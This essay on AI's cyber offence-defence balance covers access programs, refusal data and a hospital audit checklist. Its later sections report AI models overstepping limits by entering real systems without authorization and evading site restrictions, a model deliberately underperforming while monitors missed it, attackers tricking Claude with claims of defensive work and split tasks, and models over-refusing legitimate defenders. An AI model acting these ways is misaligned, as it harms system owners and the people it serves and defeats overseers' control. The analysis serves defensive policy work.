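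The factors also affect one another. Corsi and colleagues mention that somebody turned GPT-J, an open model small enough to run easily in many places, into WormGPT, a tool for cybercriminals. Once people could download the model, the developer's control over access no longer mattered. When access is tight, a system's capability matters much less, and Corsi and colleagues consider controlling access one of the most effective measures.

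They expect attackers to have a natural advantage in many uses of AI, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. This is plausible for disinformation, because a forger needs only one convincing video, while defenders have to reach everyone who saw it. It is less convincing for software, because one patch can protect millions of machines if their owners install it.

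### Who gets new technology first

*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) gives a reason to expect defenders to stay ahead. New technologies are usually expensive at first, so large organizations get them before small ones. At its peak, the project to build the atomic bomb employed about one in a thousand American workers, and only governments have ever built one. Most people do not want to hurt others, so groups that do tend to be small and have to wait until the technology gets cheaper.

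In Clancy's model, the number of new capabilities grows by a fraction g each year. A share s of them is useful for protection and a share o for attack. Large organizations can use all of them at once for protection, and small groups get them T years later and use them to attack. At any time:

protective capabilities / offensive capabilities = (s / o) × (1 + g)^T

If s and o are equal and small groups get capabilities 20 years after large organizations do, then at 3 percent annual growth in capabilities, large organizations have about 1.8 protective capabilities for every offensive one in the hands of small groups. At 2 percent growth, they have about 1.5. Faster science therefore widens the defenders' lead, even though it also produces dangerous technology sooner.

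Clancy considers the possibility that AI gives small groups immediate access to a share x of the capabilities they would otherwise have to wait for. The ratio becomes:

s / (o × ((1 − x) / (1 + g)^T + x))

Clancy's printed formula ends in "+ 1", but the algebra gives "+ x". If x is one half, the lead of 1.8 shrinks to about 1.3. If AI opens everything at once, the lead disappears. For AI models themselves, the wait may already be short, since leading Chinese models are only months behind American ones on cyber tasks.

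The model has two weaknesses as a guide to particular tasks. It assumes that only small groups attack, although governments run some of the most capable hacking operations. It also counts all capabilities equally, regardless of what they do, so a new weapon counts the same as a slightly better filter. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) illustrates the second problem with protein prediction. Even a very capable system may not easily find cures for toxic agents that somebody designed with a somewhat weaker one, in which case having the better system first doesn't produce a defense.

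### The case that some weapons will stay ahead

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a broader version of this argument. Barnett and Scher expect some new technologies, such as biological weapons, to remain much easier to build than to stop. They call it reckless to rely on defensive technology to keep the world safe once dangerous AI capabilities have spread widely.

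They argue that defenses have to work against every kind of weapon that could cause a catastrophe, while an attacker needs only one that gets through. If there were five such weapons and each defense had an independent 90 percent chance of being good enough, the chance that all five were good enough would be only about 59 percent. They also argue that the threat of retaliation may restrain a government but won't stop a suicidal terrorist, so defenders have to be able to block the attack itself.

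Garfinkel and Dafoe's optimistic result rests partly on the assumption that defenders can stop an attack at any point they fully cover. This usually holds for software, because attackers can't use a flaw on a machine once its owner has installed a correct patch. It may not hold for a new pathogen, because scientists can know its entire genome and still have no vaccine ready. If it doesn't, greater effort by both sides could keep helping the attacker for a long time.

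But defenders don't always need a separate defense against each weapon. Filters and good masks work against many airborne pathogens, including unidentified ones. Whether Barnett and Scher are right about biology therefore depends largely on how cheaply people could install such general protections, and the evidence that air filters reduce infections is still weak. Barnett and Scher concede that defensive acceleration may avoid some risks, and that strong controls on the supply of dangerous materials could make it more workable, though they think such controls would need much more government involvement.

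### Rare catastrophes and changes in behavior

Estimates of this kind work best for events that happen often enough to count. In Clancy's larger study, a very rare event dominates the result. The study examines whether faster science does more good than harm if it also brings forward a time when small groups can engineer pandemics. If only ordinary deaths count, the benefits are much larger than the harm. The extra risk of death would have to exceed roughly 0.13 to 0.15 percent per person per year to cancel the benefits, and even the forecasts from the more pessimistic of two groups implied about 0.04 percent.

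Accounting for the risk of human extinction changes the answer. Clancy used forecasts from a tournament of specialists and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions. The specialists' forecasts implied an annual extinction risk from engineered pandemics about 140 times as high as the superforecasters' did. On the specialists' figures, faster science is net harmful if one values humanity's long-run future at more than roughly 100 to 500 years of the world's present well-being. That threshold is 20,000 to 100,000 years on the superforecasters' figures.

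Clancy leans toward the superforecasters for two reasons. Participants who best predicted what others would say gave lower estimates of extinction risk, and those most worried about AI were also more worried about asteroids and volcanoes, which suggests a general pessimism. These reasons are sensible, but only 14 biosecurity specialists took part, and nobody can check forecasts of human extinction against past cases. Someone judging a tool that slightly raises the chance of an engineered pandemic cannot resolve this disagreement by calculating more carefully.

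People also change their behavior when a tool appears, so a, d and f do not stay fixed while someone estimates them. In Jervis's security dilemma, for example, a country's defenses lead its neighbors to arm. In Majumdar and Chavan's model, a defender first decides how much to spend on finding flaws before an attack and on repairing the damage afterwards. The attacker sees this and decides how hard to search. Faster repair shortens the time an intruder can profit, so it can discourage attacks even if the defender closes no flaws in advance. The worked example leaves out this effect.

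The attackers in this model can only search harder or give up, but real attackers can also choose another victim. If break-ins at a hospital fall after it installs a good defensive tool, the tool may have prevented those attacks or sent them to a hospital that installs patches late, and the first hospital's records cannot show which.

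## Conditions that keep a task defensive

Attackers who move on to an easier victim still need tools, and the companies that run the strongest AI models decide who may use those models. Differential access means giving defenders earlier or fuller use of a capable model than others get. A developer can release a weak model to everyone and encourage defenders to adopt it. It can check applicants for a stronger model and limit what each may do. It can restrict its strongest model to a handful of organizations, or keep the model to itself and use it to test others' defenses for them. Even the strictest approach must benefit some defenders, because if nobody could use the model, organizations would be unprepared when attackers got similar abilities elsewhere.

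The policy requires more care from users as models become more powerful, which excludes many who need help most. A large software maker has staff who can guard the model and fix the flaws it finds, but a small hospital may have nobody to do either.

Whether a task stays defensive depends on access, but also on who asks for it, whose system it concerns, who receives the result, how long defenders have the ability before attackers do, and how the AI behaves while it works.

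### Who asks

For Project Glasswing, Anthropic picked the participants. In October 2026 it moved to a system of applications. Its Cyber Verification Program had previously loosened the safety filters on less capable models for approved security workers. The program now has three tiers, all of which include the Mythos models, and Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) puts the existing Glasswing members in the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives the terms:

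| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work it covers | Responding to break-ins, analyzing malware, confirming flaws | Authorized simulated attacks, writing exploits | Authorized attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Limit on users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

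People outside the program can still use Anthropic's public models to review code and patch known flaws.

Higher tiers of access require more proof. An individual applying for Defense Access must show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. A company's in-house testing team applying for Red Team Access must show that the company runs a serious security program, for example with an audit certificate or a bug bounty that has paid researchers for at least a year. The team must also name its leader and give evidence of skill, such as professional certificates or a redacted test report.

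OpenAI has a similar program, Daybreak, with two levels. Daybreak Blue is for defensive work such as reviewing code and investigating incidents, and Daybreak Red is for simulating attacks (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on November 5, 2026, first to a few approved Red customers, with the other Red customers to follow within weeks. Google gives vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual restrictions on cyber work.

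Vetting shows who an applicant is and what they have done, but it is weaker evidence of what they will do next. An honest company can employ a dishonest tester or have a password stolen, and the thief could then use a model that refuses very little. Many of the rules therefore concern account security. Anthropic's Red Team tier requires background checks, company-controlled devices and access keys that expire within a week. OpenAI has required hardware security keys for individual Daybreak accounts since September (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026).

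The companies that vet applicants also sell the product. Shao reports that OpenAI sees security as an important way to increase its sales to businesses, which gives it a reason to approve applicants generously, though fear of a public disaster is a reason for caution. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that by June, organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and lobbying favors those who can afford it. Published criteria are better, but Anthropic reviews Specialized Access applications together with the US government, so one government has a say in who counts as a defender of the world's critical systems.

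### Whether the wording of a request reveals an attacker

Vetting matters more because the evidence suggests that models are bad at telling defenders from attackers by reading their requests, and that they mistake each for the other.

In 2026, David Campbell and colleagues tested models on 2,390 real, legitimate requests from an American student competition in which teams defend computer networks against professional testers. The models refused requests containing words that sound like hacking 2.72 times as often as equivalent requests in neutral language. They refused 43.8 percent of requests for help strengthening a system's defenses. They also refused more often when users explained that they had permission. None of the requests came from attackers, so the study measured only wrong refusals.

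Attackers can also claim a defensive purpose. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about thirty organizations and broken into a few. The hackers had told the model that they worked for a legitimate security firm doing defensive tests, and had split the attack into small steps that looked harmless on their own. A single case doesn't show how often models wrongly help attackers, but it shows why a stated purpose is poor evidence that a task is defensive.

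Models are better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones when the subject itself suggests harm. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to produce a nerve agent, whereas security testers routinely ask for exploits. In 2025 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic tested filters against 10,000 prompts designed to extract help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. The filters cut the share that succeeded from 86 percent to 4.4 percent, and refusals on ordinary conversations rose by only 0.38 percentage points.

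OpenAI measured how access affects a model's responses to requests of that kind. It asked for advanced techniques, such as getting past a login or combining several flaws into one attack, and counted how often the model complied.

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
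| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Daybreak Blue removes the external filters that screen requests, but this hardly changed the result because GPT-5.6 Sol still refused. Training a separate model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, to refuse less did change it. One of OpenAI's sample prompts asks for a program that gets around a Mac's password protection and reads the browser's stored login data. The program could help a tester show a client the danger or help a thief take over accounts. GPT-5.6-Cyber answered this prompt and GPT-5.6 Sol refused it, though neither could verify who was asking.

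The table therefore doesn't show that either model sorts people correctly. If all the requests came from professional testers, Sol would be wrong about 98 percent of the time, and if they all came from thieves, GPT-5.6-Cyber would be wrong 95 percent of the time. OpenAI has to separate testers from thieves when it approves their accounts.

Filtering is harder when defenders greatly outnumber criminals, because even an accurate filter will then refuse more defenders than criminals. In an invented example, 10,000 people ask for help with an exploit, and 100 of them are criminals. A filter that judges 95 percent of each group correctly blocks 95 criminals and helps 5, but it also refuses 495 of the 9,900 defenders, who make up about five in six of the people it turns away. A looser filter that refuses only 1 percent of defenders and catches 80 percent of criminals would turn away 99 defenders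 and help 20 criminals.

Companies can do better by looking at more than one message. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* reports that the company trained the model to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. That would help against attackers who split their work into innocent-looking steps, if they keep using one account.

### Whose system

A verified tester who attacks a server without authorization is still an intruder. Anthropic therefore separates internal use, meaning work on an organization's own code, products and infrastructure, from work for customers, which needs separate approval. Independent researchers' work on other people's software also counts as internal if they do it for a bug bounty or report the flaws through coordinated disclosure. In-house and government red teams must confirm that someone with authority over the system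 approves each test in advance.

Some acts are forbidden in every tier regardless of ownership, including extortion, damage to physical equipment and mass destruction of data. These bans resemble the quantity limits in the chemical weapons treaty, because no plausible defensive purpose would need such acts.

Most of these checks rely on the customer's word. Anthropic already asks customers who reach Claude through a cloud company to run a command proving that they administer the account. Developers could ask for similar proof about the target, for instance by having the tester place a particular file on the server, as website owners do to show search engines that they control a site. This would work for a server but not for downloadable software, because anyone can have a copy of a program without being responsible for it. For such software, a plan to report the flaws is better evidence.

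### Who receives the result

Anthropic distinguishes three ways a security firm might pass the model's work to customers. In a managed service, the firm's staff run the model and customers see only a finished report that the staff have reviewed. A constrained product lets customers use a defensive tool but not direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts applications for both. It does not yet approve the third kind, products whose customers can write their own prompts, because the firm would be giving them the capability as well as the result.

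Even the right recipient can be told about too many flaws at once. Researchers using GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser. They also built working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of most servers, and 588 of those flaws were new. An attacker who already has ordinary access to a machine can use the Linux exploits to take complete control of it. Linux's maintainers are the right people to tell, but until they have repaired the flaws and users have installed the repairs, a list of 588 new ways to take over a server would be extremely valuable to a thief.

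The quality of the write-up also matters. GPT-5.6-Cyber scored below the general model it was built on in an OpenAI test of finding flaws and writing them up. OpenAI attributes the lower score to shorter, less detailed reports. A model that has become better at breaking into systems may be somewhat less useful to the person who has to fix the flaws.

Records of the work are results too. Anthropic keeps the data of most users in its program so that it can watch for misuse, though some organizations are exempt. Keeping these records helps enforce the other conditions but raises the same disclosure problem as arms inspections.

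### How long defenders have it first

VPN Central's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing as Claude Mythos Preview Reaches 150 More Organizations* reports Anthropic's estimate that models as capable as Mythos Preview could become more common within six to twelve months. British testers found a lag of four to seven months between American and Chinese models, which fits that estimate.

Even if defenders found a flaw on the first day of a six-month head start, a project that took ten weeks to repair it, as PHP's maintainers did, would leave users about 16 weeks to install the repair. A good security team can do this, but an organization that updates its software once a year cannot, so the head start protects it only if its suppliers install the repair for it.

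Defenders also have to use their head start. Glasswing firms published far more flaws after they got the model, though nobody has shown that attacks on them fell. A developer can lengthen the head start by delaying the public release. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI did this with Astra in August after safety tests found critical hacking abilities. OpenAI gave vetted defenders GPT-5.6-Cyber a few days later. But one company can't delay its competitors' releases, and nobody can recall an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

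### Saxe's case against restriction

Joshua Saxe, a security researcher who has worked on AI security at Meta, thinks these programs have the wrong default. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026), he argues that restriction hurts defenders more than attackers. Defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the software under attack, so they can check it before release. They also have a strong reason to adopt AI quickly because they are currently losing, whereas a skilled team of attackers can already break into almost any organization by traditional means.

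Attackers have little need for a restricted model. Saxe points out that open-weight models are only months behind, and that criminals can remove their safety training and retrain them for attack. A criminal would be foolish to rely on a company's model, where a dedicated team watches for misuse. Saxe therefore wants American companies to offer their strongest cyber capabilities widely, while monitoring for abuse and responding to it quickly. Saxe also wants them to release stronger open-weight models, because otherwise much of the democratic world may run its computers with models that the Chinese government indirectly controls.

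The argument about wrong refusals is strong, and the companies partly concede it. Axios reported in August that many defenders were facing high refusal rates from the leading models. In June, Anthropic's head of product management for research told Axios that the company's cautious launch of Claude Fable 5 might drive some legitimate security work away from the model.

The claim that attackers will avoid monitored models is weaker. The group Anthropic caught in 2025 was using a monitored model, presumably because it was better or easier to use than the alternatives. Anthropic's monitoring caught the group, which supports Saxe's remedy, but only after some break-ins had succeeded. Saxe wrote in July that AI had mostly improved attackers' existing methods, but by the autumn Google was reporting AI that turned flaws into working attacks without human help.

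Saxe says the important factors are who adopts the capability, how, and how fast. Murphy and Stone, whose forecast concerned organizations that update late, could agree and still fear a wide release, since criminals can adopt a new tool in days and a hospital may need a year. Applying different defaults to different steps would help. Nearly everybody should be able to get help with reviewing code, confirming a flaw in their own product and writing a patch, because refusing these requests mostly hurts defenders. Exploits that work against live systems help an attacker much more, so it is reasonable to ask who wants them. Anthropic's tiers roughly follow this distinction, though the company admits that its filters still block some permitted work.

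The case for open-weight models does not make the released model's tasks defensive, because a developer that publishes the weights gives up every condition on access. That case is about dependence on China, and it may be right on those grounds.

### Small open-source projects

Another complaint is that the programs favor large companies. O'Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, accepts that restricting the model is a practical response and gives big vendors a head start. But those vendors' products depend on open-source projects without corporate security budgets, and the maintainers of those projects will be exposed when similar tools spread.

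OpenAI itself wrote in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* that too many defenders lack access. Since the summer, OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried to reach more of them. Individual maintainers can apply for Anthropic's Defense Access, and approved individuals can join both levels of OpenAI's Daybreak. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for organizations that patch open-source software, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* offers defenders $1 billion in credits. O'Shei describes access as being for those who can afford expensive compliance contracts. That is therefore too harsh for ordinary defensive work, though it still fits Anthropic's upper tiers.

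Credits pay for computing, but volunteer maintainers usually lack time. More scanning produces more reports, and somebody has to read each one, decide whether it is right and repair the code without breaking anything else. Paying maintainers for their hours, as one grant does for security work on PHP, probably does more than credits to turn reports into repairs.

### How the AI behaves

A task can meet all the other conditions and still go wrong because of what the AI does. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems. All four happened during tests of the models' hacking skills, which developers run for protective reasons. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected the models to the internet.

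Anthropic found the first three cases by searching about 141,000 records of its tests. That search missed some records, and a fourth case, from January 2026, turned up later. The company then scanned roughly 481 million records, used Claude to examine the 9.2 million that showed possible signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious. The scan suggests that such incidents are rare, but one may still go unnoticed for some time.

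A second report, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026), describes four kinds of milder behavior. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on the tool that fetches web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic said the known cases had minimal real-world impact, and it informed the agencies and the White House. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

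A tester wants an AI system to get around obstacles on a server it has permission to examine, but nobody wants it to do so outside that server. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says that the company trained the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. This training is useful, but it can't help much if the scope is described wrongly, as it was in the four incidents. Technical barriers still work when the instructions are mistaken. OpenAI advises customers to run the models in isolated environments away from sensitive systems and the open internet, to test those barriers regularly, and to add a separate check on risky actions before they happen.

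An AI system can also do too little. Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reports that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research without saying so, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. Nobody has shown that Astra does this in a customer's security audit. If it did, the customer would receive a short list of flaws and conclude the software was sound.

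Testing the model beforehand may not reveal either problem. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Checks during the actual work are therefore more informative. One such check is to hide a few known flaws in the software and see whether the AI reports them.

### A checklist for one hospital audit

A hospital might ask an AI agent to audit its appointment and patient records software, confirm which flaws are real and report them.

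| Question | A good answer | A reason to stop or change the task |
|---|---|---|
| Who asks? | The head of security, from a verified account with a hardware key | The request comes from a personal account, and no manager has approved it |
| Whose system? | A copy of the hospital's own software, filled with invented patients | The agent would test live machines that treat patients, or a supplier's servers without its consent |
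| Who receives the result? | Named staff, and the maker of each faulty program | Nobody has time to make or install repairs |
| How long do defenders have? | Repairs begin as soon as the agent confirms a serious flaw | The hospital will not act before next year's budget |
| How does the AI behave? | It can reach only the copy, a person reads its logs, and it finds the flaws that staff planted | It tries to get around a barrier, or misses the planted flaws |

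If the answers are good, the audit is defensive, and the hospital could probably do it with Anthropic's Defense Access, which covers confirming flaws. A simulated break-in would require Red Team Access, which few hospitals would qualify for. The hospital could hire a testing firm instead. The firm would need its own place in the program and approval to work for customers, and the hospital would receive a finished report.

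The third question is the one a hospital is most likely to fail. If its only technician is already months behind on updates, an audit would mainly add a confidential list of weaknesses that someone could steal. The technician should first give the agent the smaller task of installing already published patches, and order the audit once somebody can act on it.
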